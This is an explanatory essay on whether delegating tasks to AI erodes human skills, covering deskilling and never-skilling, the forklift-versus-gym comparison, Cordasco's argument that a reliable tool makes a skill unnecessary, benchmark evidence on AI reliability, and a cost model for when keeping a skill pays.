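# Does handing a task to AI make the human skill unnecessary? The deskilling debate

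## What deskilling means and where the worry comes from

Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. The word has an older meaning in the study of work, where it refers to redesigning jobs so that they need less skill. AI systems can now write software, draft contracts and read medical scans, and people in many trades give them tasks they used to do themselves. The deskilling debate is about whether these people, or anyone else, should be concerned if they lose their skills as a result.

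Much of the argument is about programming. In *Stack Underflow*, a summer 2026 essay in The New Atlantis, a software engineer at a big technology company describes taking a coding test, half for fun. The problem was simple, and the engineer, who had been programming for over a decade, could have taught someone else the solution. But the engineer got stuck almost at once trying to write a tree, a basic branching structure for storing data, in Java, and gave up. At work, the engineer gives instructions to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps on its own. The engineer says people in the job now check that the result runs and hardly look at the code.

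One engineer approves code they could no longer write, and goes back and forth on whether losing that skill matters. Few people missed assembly language, the close-to-the-machine notation that early programmers used, once languages like Python had taken over, yet the engineer also calls the loss of coding "decapitating".

Many programmers are in the same position. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated three quarters of its new code, according to 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*. Developers also told 404 Media that they felt they were getting worse at their jobs. The writer Cal Newport surveyed more than 300 developers that winter and reports in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that most had moved from writing code to instructing agents. These accounts don't measure anyone's skill, but they explain why the question feels urgent to the people asking it.

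### The terms, applied to one programmer

A skill is a learned ability to do a kind of task well, measured by what a person can do without the tool. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, which people use for every task. Skills develop with practice and fade without it. The basic abilities seem much harder to change, though the researchers leave open how years of handing work to AI might affect them, especially in young children. On this account, the engineer who fails a coding test has lost a skill rather than become stupid.

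The skill in question is narrower even than "programming". The engineer still knew how to plan a large system but had become worse at writing the code. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, the software engineer Addy Osmani similarly separates writing code from reading it. He says people can still review code competently after they have lost the ability to write it from scratch, up to a point. Where that point lies matters a good deal to the deskilling debate.

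Delegation means giving a whole task to a tool and taking the result, rather than doing the task oneself with the tool's help. Cash and colleagues illustrate the degrees in between with a student who has a maths problem. The student might have the AI submit the answer, read the AI's solution first, ask for an explanation as well, or ask only for a hint about how to begin. The engineer is close to full delegation, and says a typical instruction is to ship the code if it works, and otherwise to fix it and report how.

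Performance can therefore be measured in two ways. Unaided performance is how well the person does the task without the tool, which is what the coding test measured. Joint performance is how well the person and the tool do the task together, which is mostly what an employer sees. The two can move in opposite directions. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the AI system Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average they put their productivity gain from Claude at 50 percent, while some of those interviewed said their coding skills were wasting away. These are self-reports, and not anonymous ones, from people whose employer sells the tool. The number of code changes merged per engineer per day is firmer evidence. It rose by 67 percent when the engineering staff took up the company's coding agent, but it measures only volume and includes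 bad code.

Not everybody accepts that unaided performance is what matters. A reader disputed it in a comment on Cordasco's *No, AI won't deskill students*, a June 2026 post that defends giving students AI. The reader drew on Edwin Hutchins's work on aircraft cockpits, where memory is spread across the pilots and their instruments. On this view, a student with only a pencil and their own memory is just one possible arrangement of person and equipment, and a deliberately poor one. That may be true, but a definition of skill still has to identify something the person keeps when the equipment is gone. Otherwise there is no skill to lose, and the two sides have nothing to disagree about.

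In these terms, the engineer was deskilled, because unaided performance fell below a level it had once reached. A student who has handed every programming assignment to Claude since the first week of college never reached such a level. This is never-skilling, failing to acquire a skill because the tool did the tasks that would have taught it. The engineer in The New Atlantis thinks such students are doomed and likens them to people who haven't spoken Spanish since high school, but the comparison is wrong because those people did once speak some Spanish. One engineer whom Anthropic interviewed was confident that faded skills would come back if needed, but a student who never had them can't count on that.

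Medical educators also use the term mis-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) defines it as acquiring a flawed competence that looks like real learning, such as when a trainee learns the tool's errors along with its answers.

### Three claims in one word

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah calls de-skilling a catchall for very different kinds of loss, some serious and some trivial. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, Samuel Greengard's article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, applies the term to archers who lost their work to gunpowder, untrained people who do skilled work with AI and so drive down wages, and doctors who did worse at spotting growths when they lost their AI assistance. These examples describe, in order, a skill that has lost its use, a job that needs less skill, and a person whose ability has declined. Any one of these can happen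 without the other two.

Ability can decline while nothing else changes. The lapsed Spanish speaker has lost some ability, but no employer has redesigned a job, and Spanish is as useful as ever. Pilots may be a more serious example. Autopilot takes away much of their practice, yet the skill of flying by hand has not gone out of date, as Belshaw (2026) points out in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*. The skill is just not visible until someone needs it.

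A job can come to need less skill while the worker's ability and the skill's usefulness both survive. A senior engineer in Silicon Valley told Newport in January 2026 that he now worked only through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Months later he wrote again. Features that he had generated with the agent had crashed the company's product twice, and his boss had said that a third time would cost him his job. He went back to writing most of his code by hand. For those months his work had asked for much less hand-coding, but he could evidently still do it, and he found that he still needed to. (He had changed the job himself, which is not how it usually goes.)

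A skill can also lose its use while the person who has it stays as good as ever. The comptometer was a mechanical calculator whose operator pressed several keys at once, entering 233, for example, with a single three-finger press. A skilled operator could total a month's expenses much faster than anyone can today, according to *The Last Solo Programmers* in Communications of the ACM. An operator who had kept in practice would be just as able now, but nobody would hire them. Paul Taylor, who compares writing software to carpentry, suggested in the London Review of Books in 2026 that programming is approaching the same point.

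Cordasco would not call that last kind of case deskilling. His example is long division, which few people can still do confidently on paper. People stopped needing it and then lost the ability, and in his view they lost nothing they still had a use for. He sees other reasons to value a skill, such as independence or the pleasure of being good at something, but he thinks the deskilling worry is about capacities people still need. He has a point, since it would be strange to mourn every obsolete technique. But if only a needed skill can count as lost, nobody can say whether the engineer has been deskilled without first settling whether anyone still needs to write code by hand, which is the question in dispute. It is clearer to use "deskilling" for the decline in ability and to ask separately whether the decline does any harm.

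The claims also need different kinds of evidence. A test without the tool can show whether the engineer's ability has declined. Pay and hiring records can help show whether the job now takes less skill. Whether writing code by hand is still useful depends on how often the agents fail and who can fix the problems when they do.

### Thamus and Braverman

The worry about ability is very old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BCE, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents writing and promises King Thamus that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on it and stop practising their memory. He calls it "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding" in Harold Fowler's translation, which the Perseus library hosts.

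This first complaint describes deskilling through disuse. Thamus then makes a separate complaint that pupils will read many things without instruction and seem to know them, while remaining mostly ignorant. This is closer to never-skilling, and nobody notices it because a pupil with a book to hand can pass for one who understands. A few lines later, Socrates concludes that written words are useful only for reminding someone who already knows the subject. He also complains that a text can only repeat itself when questioned, but this objection does not apply to a chatbot, which can answer follow-up questions.

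Thamus may have been right that writing would weaken people's memory, even if writing was worth the loss. People often bring up the story to make fun of the worry, since Plato wrote it down and writing has worked out rather well.

Thamus also makes a political point in the passage when he tells Theuth that the inventor of an art is not the one to judge its usefulness or harm. The philosopher Eric Schliesser thinks readers usually skip this. He wrote *On The Governance of LLMs, and The University (of Chicago)* (2026) in reply to Cordasco, after the University of Chicago announced that it would give all its students and staff access to Claude. He takes King Thamus to be a regulator who looks beyond the gain or loss to each user and considers the effects on everyone else. On this reading, one danger is that an official reads a report and believes he knows the facts behind it. Another is that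 users of a new technique grow boastful, even when they really are getting more done, and that this unsettles a society. The first is a stretch, since the passage is about pupils and not officials, but Thamus does warn that people who only seem wise will be hard to get along with, which gives the second some support.

The older sense of deskilling, which concerns jobs, owes most to the American Marxist Harry Braverman and his 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. Braverman argued that employers deliberately take skill out of work to cut wages and gain control. A craftsman who alone knows how to do a job can bargain over its pace and pay. If managers study the job, keep the planning for themselves and divide the rest into simple steps, they can hire lower-paid workers for most of the steps and replace any of them easily. New machinery makes this easier. Skilled workers may not have forgotten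 anything, but they now have less bargaining power.

Newport, in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, applies the deskilling thesis to coding agents. He was responding to a post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who described running five agents at once and switching between them to check and correct their work. Newport expects this way of working to leave fewer and worse-paid jobs, because he thinks managing agents takes much less skill than writing good code, and he sees technology companies as the only clear winners. He offers no wage figures, and one of his readers predicted the reverse, that engineers with the judgment to run many agents well would be in great demand. They disagree about whether directing agents takes less skill than programming or a different skill that is just as scarce, and Braverman's suspicion about motives doesn't settle that question.

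Belshaw takes a simpler lesson from Braverman, that what matters is who decides. If a programmer drops a skill that no longer has value to them, Belshaw would call it unlearning, and he sees no harm in it. He views it differently when management automates part of the job without asking. The engineer in The New Atlantis falls between these two cases. Nobody forbade writing code by hand, but managers at the big companies now tell engineers to use AI in everything they do, and the engineers understand that their jobs may depend on it.

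### Two answers to the engineer's question

In Anthropic's interviews with staff, one engineer agreed that their skills were atrophying but said they no longer needed them. Another was less worried about losing the skills than about being able to oversee the AI safely without them.

The dependence argument is that if a tool does a task reliably and is always available, losing the skill does no harm, just as a person with a forklift doesn't need to be strong. By this reasoning, the engineer who can no longer build a tree in Java is no worse off than the many programmers who never learned assembly language.

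The supervision argument is that people must keep a skill so they can judge and correct the tool's output. An engineer who can no longer write the code will eventually approve code that is wrong and be unable to tell.

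## The forklift comparison: tasks done for the result and tasks done for the exercise

People who want students to keep writing their own essays use the forklift comparison too. In an August 2024 New Yorker essay, *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared using ChatGPT for assignments to "bringing a forklift into the weight room", since the forklift lifts the weights without making the student any fitter. Chiang says teachers set essays to strengthen students' thinking, which he expects to help in any later job, just as lifting weights helps in any sport. He credits the linguist Emily Bender with the point that teachers don't set essays because the world needs more of them.

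In a warehouse the same machine is plainly the right tool. The boxes have to get to the other end of the building, and it makes no difference whose muscles moved them. Chiang accepts that some writing is like this. Some text, he says, "simply needs to exist", for instance to satisfy a bureaucratic requirement, and he doesn't blame people for producing it with whatever tool they have. (He does expect organisations to demand more of it as a result, until one person uses AI to expand a bulleted list into a document and the recipient uses AI to shrink it back into a list.)

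The forklift comparison supports delegating tasks done for the result, like moving pallets in a warehouse, and argues against delegating tasks done for the exercise, like lifting weights in a gym. Anyone who uses it has to decide first which kind of task they are discussing.

### A rule for when to delegate

In *Keep the Robots Out of the Gym*, Daniel Miessler (2025) turned the comparison into a rule he calls "Job vs. Gym". A machine may as well do the lifting in a manual job, where the goal is to move the object, but at the gym the goal is to lift it. Miessler therefore advises people to delegate a task when they want only the output, and to do it themselves when doing it is the point.

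In his July 2026 essay *Should You Use AI for a Task*, the security expert Bruce Schneier credits Miessler with the idea. He says AI can do a task that has to be done when nobody cares how, but probably shouldn't when the way it is done matters at least as much as the result.

Schneier says people should ask whether a task is work or gym only once they are confident that the AI can do it well, that its mistakes will be few and correctable, and that it is secure against attackers who might influence its results. This condition rules out more tasks than he seems to think. He lists legal briefs among the dry, accurate writing that AI is good at, but one of his readers replied with a list of cases in which courts had penalised lawyers for AI-written briefs that cited authorities that don't exist.

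Miessler and Schneier would also sort some tasks differently. Miessler sorts them by what they mean to the person doing them. He counts critical thinking, problem solving and building arguments as gym tasks, even when he is paid for them, because they are central to how he sees himself and he wants to get better at them. Since most of his work is thinking, a lot of his job consists of gym tasks. He admits that he will hand much of it to AI anyway, so he has set up a weekly session in which his AI assistant reviews the gym tasks it did for him and quizzes him on how it did them and why.

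### Trying the rule on four tasks

A farmer choosing between a tractor and a hoe is the easiest case. The farmer needs the field turned, and turning it by hand wouldn't make the crop grow any better, so the rule favours the tractor. Hoeing was also exercise, so after some years of driving the tractor the farmer would probably struggle to hoe all day. That loss is tolerable because the farmer can get strong in other ways. The essayist and investor Paul Graham (2024) observes in *Writes and Write-Nots* that most people's jobs made them strong in preindustrial times, and that now people who want to be strong work out. But the rule considers only the person doing the task. Tractors played a big part in reducing the number of American farmers in the first half of the twentieth century, according to Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro Worker* (2026), and for a farmhand replaced by one,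 losing the job mattered more than losing the exercise.

The student essay also seems easy to classify, since Chiang and Schneier both treat it as a gym task, done for the exercise. Schneier teaches public policy, and he assigns policy memos so that his students will practise outlining, drafting and revising an argument. He explains the difference between work tasks and gym tasks in every class, and his students still use AI. He thinks they do so because the assignments are hard, they are overworked, and they fear looking bad beside classmates who use it.

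A graded essay also serves as evidence of ability. Schuetzler, in *Forklift at the gym*, adds tasks whose outcome is evidence to the usual two kinds. The teacher wants the effort, while the student may mainly want the grade, which they can show an employer. Eric Hudson, in *School is a gym, not a job*, writes that he has heard some version of that slogan at almost every school he has visited. He notes that schools reward students with grades, and that many students were looking for the shortest path to a high grade decades before AI. If a student sees the essay only as a product to deliver, the rule seems to imply that they should delegate it, which is the wrong answer. The essay then no longer shows the student's ability, and the student has to rely on the examiner not noticing.

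The result and the exercise are hard to separate in a policy memo written at work. An official needs the memo to make a decision, not to train the analyst, so it counts as a task done for the result. But Schneier says that his students find out what they think by struggling to express it, and this is probably still true after they graduate. An analyst who skips the struggle may hand in a recommendation that nobody has thought through, when the official needed the thinking as well as the text.

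Edutopia's *5 ‘Good’ AI Use Cases That Are Actually Bad for Students* (October 2026) advises teachers to identify the skills an assignment should train, then ask whether AI takes over the work that builds them. An analyst could apply the same test to each part of the memo, and delegate the formatting and the summary of last year's figures but weigh the options themselves.

The fourth task is fixing a bug, and it has been given to a junior programmer. The company wants the bug gone and doesn't care how. By Schneier's test this is work and the AI should do it, but fixing bugs is also how junior programmers become senior ones.

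### Most work is also exercise

In a comment on Schneier's essay, a reader who signs as Lambda objects that few tasks are purely work or purely exercise. Lambda argues that people mostly develop as a side effect of trying to get something done, and that going to the gym tricks the body into developing by faking work. In Lambda's example, a programmer who finds a bug by reading the code and thinking about it also learns how the code works and notices other things about it. A programmer who asks an AI to find the bug gets the same fix without learning or noticing these things.

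This is learning by doing, or gaining skill through ordinary work, and it is the most serious problem for the rule. Schneier's question makes this learning easy to miss because nobody assigned the bug as an exercise.

The value of a task as exercise depends on who is doing it. A programmer who has fixed hundreds of similar bugs may learn very little from the next one. The researcher Matt Beane told Communications of the ACM that AI often lets senior engineers work faster and better, while the same systems can harm younger workers, who benefit from working with experts. Rousse and Scapini (2026) share this worry. They describe a new kind of expert who directs AI and vouches for the quality of its work, and they warn that AI so far appears to be eroding the entry-level jobs in which people used to develop the judgment for that role. Fixing a bug is at least half gym exercise for a junior engineer,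 even if it is only a warehouse task for a senior one. An employer who sees only that the bug was fixed can't tell which kind of task it was. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) warns researchers against a similar mistake, which is to treat better performance with AI as proof of lasting knowledge or skill.

The rule can still hold if people stop classifying whole tasks as done either for the result or for the exercise. They would have to ask how much practice a task gives them, whether they need that practice, and whether they could get it some other way. The last question is often the hardest. A farmer who gives up the hoe can exercise at a gym, but it is less clear how a programmer who gives up fixing bugs would replace that practice.

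Miessler's weekly quiz is one attempt. It makes him explain what the AI did, which is surely better than not looking, but explaining a solution is different from finding one, and he gives no evidence that the quiz keeps his skills up. The political scientist Andrew Heiss (2026), in *AI for Me, Not (Yet) for Thee*, does more of the work himself. He tries out a new technique with AI on a practice data set, then adapts the code to his real data on his own. He reports that he has learned a great deal this way but hasn't become much faster. That is one user's impression, but the trade-off is what you would expect, since practice takes time.

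Someone has to give up the time for practice and, as Schneier says, nobody pays people to go to the gym. If the AI fixes the bug, the company gets its fix at once, but the junior programmer misses the practice. Who should pay for practice that used to come free with the job is therefore partly an economic question.

### How writing with AI differs from driving a forklift

A mistake in AI writing is harder to notice than a forklift dropping a load, because a wrong paragraph can look exactly like a right one. Another of Schneier's readers complains of looking up how to do something in a piece of software and finding AI-written instructions, sometimes with screenshots, for menu items that don't exist. Because such mistakes are hard to notice, Schneier's condition is also harder to meet than it sounds. A warehouse manager can confirm that a forklift is up to the job by watching it for a morning,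 but somebody has to check the AI's paragraphs against the facts before anyone can know that it makes few mistakes.

Checking AI's writing may require the ability that the writer has stopped using, whereas a forklift driver can lose muscle and drive as well as ever. Schneier says that his years of learning to write let him spot prose that sounds great but makes no sense, while his students, who lack that experience, take a confident and well-written essay as a sign that their ideas are good. *With a Thermomix You Lose the Ability to Cook* (Rummel, Nachtigall and Panadero, 2026) cites some evidence for this from a 2025 study by Radtke and Rummel. Novice writers in the study often revised AI-produced text only superficially, and put less mental effort into it than into revising their own drafts. The more experience they had of academic writing, the more thoroughly they revised. *Who Thinks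 First* (2026) also argues, more generally, that evaluating AI output depends on knowing enough about the task and the subject. None of this proves that a checker must be able to do the task unaided. Someone can know a subject without being able to write about it, and Rousse and Scapini's new experts vouch for work that they may be unable to do themselves.

Driving a forklift takes skill, though a different skill from lifting by hand. Under a US regulation, 29 CFR 1910.178(l), employers must train every operator through formal instruction and practical exercises, and must evaluate the operator's driving before letting them work. OSHA's *Powered Industrial Trucks (Forklift) eTool*, a guide from the federal workplace safety agency, lists the required topics, which include steering, visibility, the truck's capacity and stability, stacking loads, and the effects of ramps and pedestrians. Lifting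 by hand is not among them. Trainees may drive only under the direct supervision of someone qualified to train them, and a driver who has an accident or a near miss must have refresher training. The employer certifies each driver and must evaluate them at least every three years. Heiss, who brings the regulation into the comparison, incorrectly describes this as operators having to renew a licence.

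OSHA's *Powered Industrial Truck Operator Training* (1998), which announced the current requirements, states that they are meant to reduce injuries and deaths caused by inadequate training. So even in the warehouse, the machine replaced one skill with another that needs upkeep. A driver can learn the new skill without ever having been strong, but with AI the new skill may depend on the old one. Heiss quotes the chief technology officer of the software company Posit, who warned that people need a data scientist's skills, including coding, to use the company's own AI data analysis tool safely. The warning deserves some weight because companies don't usually tell customers that a product is no substitute for expertise.

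A forklift also lifts the whole load, whereas AI can do any share of a task. Rummel and colleagues prefer to compare AI to the Thermomix, a kitchen machine that chops, stirs and heats, and guides its owner through recipes. Some owners follow every instruction and learn little about cooking. Others change the recipes, and chefs in three-star restaurants use the machine to prepare parts of difficult dishes. Students can likewise ask AI to criticise a draft they wrote themselves. One of Schneier's readers, who likes to argue with chatbots to sharpen his own arguments, compares this to using AI as the weights in the gym. The forklift comparison is therefore a reason for students not to delegate the exercise to AI, but it doesn't show that they should avoid AI altogether.

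The kitchen comparison also has a gap. A diner can tell whether the soup is good without knowing how to make it or whether a machine made it, but it is far from clear that a reader can judge a policy memo the same way.

The gym half of the comparison also has a weakness, because it makes it seem too obvious that writing essays improves thinking in general. Strength built in the weight room helps in almost any sport, and Chiang's phrase "cognitive fitness" suggests that essay writing builds an equally general power of thought. Cash and colleagues' view that practice builds skills much more readily than basic mental abilities is a reason to doubt this. Writing essays certainly trains people to write essays, but whether it also trains them to run a meeting or judge a budget is an empirical question.

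Still, the comparison does show that people get no exercise from a task they delegate. Nobody gets stronger by watching a forklift, and a student who hands over an essay gets no practice from it, however good the essay is. But the comparison doesn't show that the student needs the practice. Athletes lift weights because they have to play the match themselves. Schneier and Chiang assume that students will likewise have to think clearly without a machine in their careers. Graham argues for this assumption. He concedes that there are few blacksmiths left and that this doesn't seem to be a problem, but he thinks writing is different because some kinds of thinking can only be done by writing. If he is wrong about that, a student who skips the practice loses about as little as someone who never learns blacksmithing.

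## The argument that a reliable tool makes the skill unnecessary

Few people today can forge a hinge or need to, because factories make good ones. Cordasco thinks the same reasoning applies to any task a person might hand to AI, such as writing an essay or solving an equation. His June 2026 post is about students, but the argument would apply to anyone who is responsible for the quality of their work.

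He starts by asking whether the AI is good at the task. Written out premise by premise, the argument goes like this:

1. AI is either good at a task or bad at it.
2. If AI is bad at the task, people still need the skill, or at least enough of it to tell when the AI has gone wrong.
3. People who still need a skill will learn it, because without it they get bad marks or bad results.
4. If AI is reliably good at the task, people no longer need the skill.
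5. Losing a skill that people no longer need costs them nothing.

If all five are true, delegation does no harm. People either keep a skill because they need it, or lose one that they don't.

The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Outsourcing Without Fear?*, says that the more people depend on outside support for a task, the less they develop their own ability to do it. He thinks people are probably much worse at mental arithmetic because of the calculator. Cordasco could accept this, since he claims only that the loss is harmless once people no longer need the skill.

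He also admits that premise 3 sometimes fails. In what he calls the messy case, a student finishes an education without learning a skill and discovers the need for it only when it is too late to learn. He blames the marking rather than AI. Students copied, crammed and leaned on templates long before AI, and a university that passes shallow work already had a problem. AI has made the problem acute by making evasive work almost effortless.

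Cordasco also allows two exceptions. Students learn some things best before they can rely on a machine, so teachers should keep a few early stages of learning free of it. And in a few jobs, an emergency can require a skill sooner than anyone could learn it, so a few people have to stay in practice. Everywhere else, Cordasco wants delegation to be the default, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants people to keep a skill. He thinks the effort people save goes into newer and more useful skills, so keeping an old one would leave less effort for those.

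Schliesser's reply is mostly about governance, and he begins by admitting that people who like each other can talk entirely past each other online. He complains that in Cordasco's post the hard social and political problems get solved "magically". In a note to an earlier version, Schliesser asks readers to look for who decides the political and tax questions that Cordasco's "we" takes for granted. It's a fair question, since Cordasco writes that "we carry the cost" of keeping surgeons and pilots ready for emergencies and doesn't say who pays. Schliesser's other target is the president of the University of Chicago, whose announcement repeatedly called Claude a tool and never used the word "risk". (He concedes that the same press release sets up an elaborate structure for governing AI.)

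Schliesser says in the reply that language models still make a fair number of errors, and that only people who look for them, care about them and have enough expertise will see them. If he is right, premise 3 is doubtful, because the people who lack a skill are the least likely to notice that they need it.

### Tools that are usually right

Premise 1 leaves out the tools people argue about, which are usually but not always right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

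The researchers, who work at Google, arranged the questions in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. When a model got credit for a family only if it succeeded consistently across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. Some of that drop is expected, since a tool that is right 97 percent of the time gets four independent answers all right only about 89 percent of the time. The drop still matters because people tend to judge a tool after trying it once or twice and then use it for a year.

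Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved reading images, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary office work. A lawyer who works with text would probably see fewer failures. The more useful lesson is that AI can fail at easy tasks even when it succeeds at hard ones. AI has lately helped to prove famous theorems, yet models of the same generation miscount mugs. Someone who checks only the hard parts of an AI's work will sometimes miss errors in the easy parts.

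A user who runs the same task several times can find some of a model's errors, but may miss those it repeats. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested how well AI models trace changes in the land through four decades of satellite images. Each model answered 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 of them, right once or twice on 13, and wrong every time on 20. A user who compared the runs would have noticed the 13, but could have missed any of the 20 where the wrong answers matched. The six leading models each had mixed results on between 11 and 28 questions, while a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, had mixed results on 100. The better models were more consistent, but part of that consistency came from getting the same questions wrong every time.

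A tool that declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong would help a great deal. The user would then know that the task needed a person, and would soon find out whether they could do it themselves. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. According to the firm's *All evaluations*, the test rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and has no penalty for refusing. Even a strong model may still guess. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy in the firm's results, 67 percent, and a net score of 43. If the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, as the firm's description suggests, the model answered about 24 percent of the questions wrongly and declined only about 9 percent.

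Even the model with the most correct answers was wrong on about one question in four. The test is hard because the firm has removed questions that had become too easy, so the error rate for everyday requests, such as a recipe, should be lower. Still, a person choosing a tool to make up for a skill they don't have should probably care more about how it fails than about how often it is right, and "good at the task" describes only how often it is right.

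### Whether bad results teach people what they lack

Premise 3 holds only if errors come to light soon enough and hurt someone who can respond by learning the skill. Cordasco describes a student who depends on an unreliable AI, hands in work full of mistakes and loses marks. The student then has a reason to learn the skill, to avoid losing marks again.

That requires a marker who can tell the difference. In Boston University's *AI Will Break Assessment Before It Fixes It* (2026), Chrysanthos Dellarocas, a professor of information systems, argues that essays and take-home assignments no longer reliably measure learning. He expects universities to move towards following how students think, revise and respond to feedback. Cordasco would presumably welcome this, since he calls AI a stress test of how universities teach and mark. But the need for this change weakens his argument more than he acknowledges,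 because Premise 3 is true only of universities that have fixed their marking. Dellarocas warns that fixing it may widen the gap between richer and poorer institutions, and students at universities that haven't fixed it already have AI.

The consequences of relying on a tool are sometimes clearer at work. The Silicon Valley engineer who went back to writing code by hand after two crashes did what premise 3 predicts, because the penalty came quickly and clearly fell on him. But he could go back only because he still had the skill. A programmer who had never learned to write code could not have done the same after the same warning.

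Bad results often harm somebody else. If a flaw in an AI-written program exposes customers' data two years later, the customers suffer first, and the programmer may have changed jobs by then. Schliesser adds that when officials mistake their reports for the facts, hardly anyone notices until something goes wrong, as with a bridge that nobody repaired, and by then a small fix is often no longer enough. An institution may eventually learn from such failures, but that does little for the person who skipped the practice.

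So premise 3 holds best where the AI is bad and its mistakes are frequent and obvious. As the AI improves, mistakes become rarer and people get fewer reminders that they need the skill, but the need doesn't shrink as fast if the remaining mistakes are serious.

### Compared with whom?

Premise 4 has better support, provided people make the right comparison. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?* (The Atlantic, October 2025), Appiah says we should compare people who use bots with people who don't, rather than humans with bots, because people mostly work together and with tools.

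Appiah's main example is colonoscopy. After doctors had worked for a period with an AI that flags growths, their detection rate without it fell by six percentage points. But a study that pooled data from 24,000 patients found that AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20 percent. Appiah concludes that doctors would be irresponsible to work without the AI out of pride. Patients would presumably agree, since they want growths found, whoever finds them.

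The two figures are in different units, though, and the difference matters. Suppose a doctor finds growths in 30 of every 100 patients. A gain of 20 percent takes that to 36 with the AI, and a fall of six points takes it to 24 without. On those numbers the doctor loses as much when the machine is off as they gain when it is on, and the trade pays as long as the machine is on for more than half of the examinations. That is an easy condition for most hospitals to meet. (The starting figure of 30 is an assumption, and so is the idea that a doctor who has lost some sharpness still gets the AI's full benefit.)

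Appiah compares the worry about deskilling with an old worry about seatbelts and antilock brakes, that drivers who felt safer would drive more recklessly and cancel out the safety benefit. Researchers found that drivers adjusted only partly, so most of the benefit remained. Similarly, a tool could make people somewhat worse at a task on their own and still leave them better off.

However, his comparison leaves out the person who uses the tool and has kept the skill. The dependence argument is for letting the skill go, so it needs a comparison between two tool users, one with the skill and one without. Evidence that people do better with the tool than without it is a reason to buy the tool, but it has little bearing on whether they should keep practising.

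Appiah partly makes this point himself when he writes that a "centaur", a human and machine working as a pair, goes in circles if the human half doesn't know what it is doing. He also describes an experiment in which people were better than an AI at telling similar birds apart, and the two together did better than either alone. With fake hotel reviews, the AI was better than the people, who second-guessed it too often and made the results worse. Premise 4 therefore looks right for spotting fake reviews, and the person should leave that task to the AI. But if the person had lost the skill of identifying birds, the pair would have lost something the AI couldn't replace.

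### What a skill has to earn

How much the skill adds depends on how often the tool errs, how serious the errors are, and how many of them a skilled person would catch.

Take a worker who gives an AI 1,000 tasks a year and checks every result. An error that gets past the worker costs $5,000. A worker who has kept up the skill catches 80 percent of the errors, and one who hasn't catches 20 percent. Keeping up the skill costs $10,000 a year in time and training. The skill is worth keeping when

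tasks × error rate × (skilled catch rate − unskilled catch rate) × loss per error > yearly cost of the skill.

With these numbers, the left side comes to $3,000,000 times the error rate, so the skill pays for itself once the tool errs on more than about 0.33 percent of tasks. At that rate, the tool makes a little over three errors a year. On average, a skilled worker misses fewer than one and an unskilled worker misses between two and three. The skill therefore prevents two losses a year, worth $10,000 in total, which equals its cost.

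If the tool instead erred on 3 percent of tasks, it would make 30 errors a year. The unskilled worker would miss 24 of them, costing $120,000, and the skilled worker would miss six, costing $30,000. Giving up the skill would then save $10,000 but add $90,000 in losses, even though most people would consider 97 percent accuracy good.

The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change:

| What changes | Error rate above which the skill pays |
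|---|---|
| Nothing (the example as described) | 0.33% |
| An uncaught error costs $500 | 3.3% |
| An uncaught error costs $50,000 | 0.033% |
| 100 tasks a year | 3.3% |
| 10,000 tasks a year | 0.033% |
| The unskilled worker catches 60% of errors | 1% |
| Keeping up the skill costs $50,000 a year | 1.7% |

Someone who asks an AI for a few low-stakes letters a year doesn't need to remember how to write them, even if the AI is fairly unreliable. A firm that sends out 10,000 high-stakes documents can let the skill disappear only if the tool errs on fewer than about one in 3,000. But it might need only one person who has the skill. If ten workers each produce 1,000 documents and one of them could check them all, the other nine can lose the skill without harming the firm. Cordasco's advice to preserve certain skills in a few particular people fits this case well, even in offices that never face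 an emergency.

Every input in the example is an assumption, and the catch rates are the least certain. If people who can't do a task can still learn to check it, as Cordasco believes, the gap between 80 and 20 percent narrows and the break-even point rises. The example also leaves out the time spent checking and the false alarms an overcautious checker raises. The $10,000 should include the value of whatever else the worker could have learned in the same hours, which is Cordasco's point about effort moving to newer skills. Average losses also don't show whether a firm could survive a single large one. A small firm that could survive ten losses of $5,000 might not survive one of $50,000, so it may have good reason to pay for the skill even well below the break-even point.

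The catch rate may also fall as the tool gets better. Appiah compares people who sign off on a machine's work to a lifeguard who spends most days watching capable swimmers in calm water. They seldom have to act, so they get out of practice. If that happens here, the skilled worker's catch rate falls from 80 percent towards the unskilled worker's 20, and the firm is paying $10,000 a year for a skill that makes little difference. The spending would be worthwhile only if it paid for real practice.

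The error rate is harder to measure than the formula makes it look. If a tool makes errors on 0.33 percent of tasks, a worker has a better than 40 percent chance of going three months without one, and could easily conclude that the tool never makes any. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below the threshold, someone who can recognise an error would have to check about 900 tasks in a row, most of a year's work, and find nothing wrong. By the time they finish, the tool will probably have changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the two highest scores on AA-Omniscience in Artificial Analysis's September results, and both had successors by mid-November.

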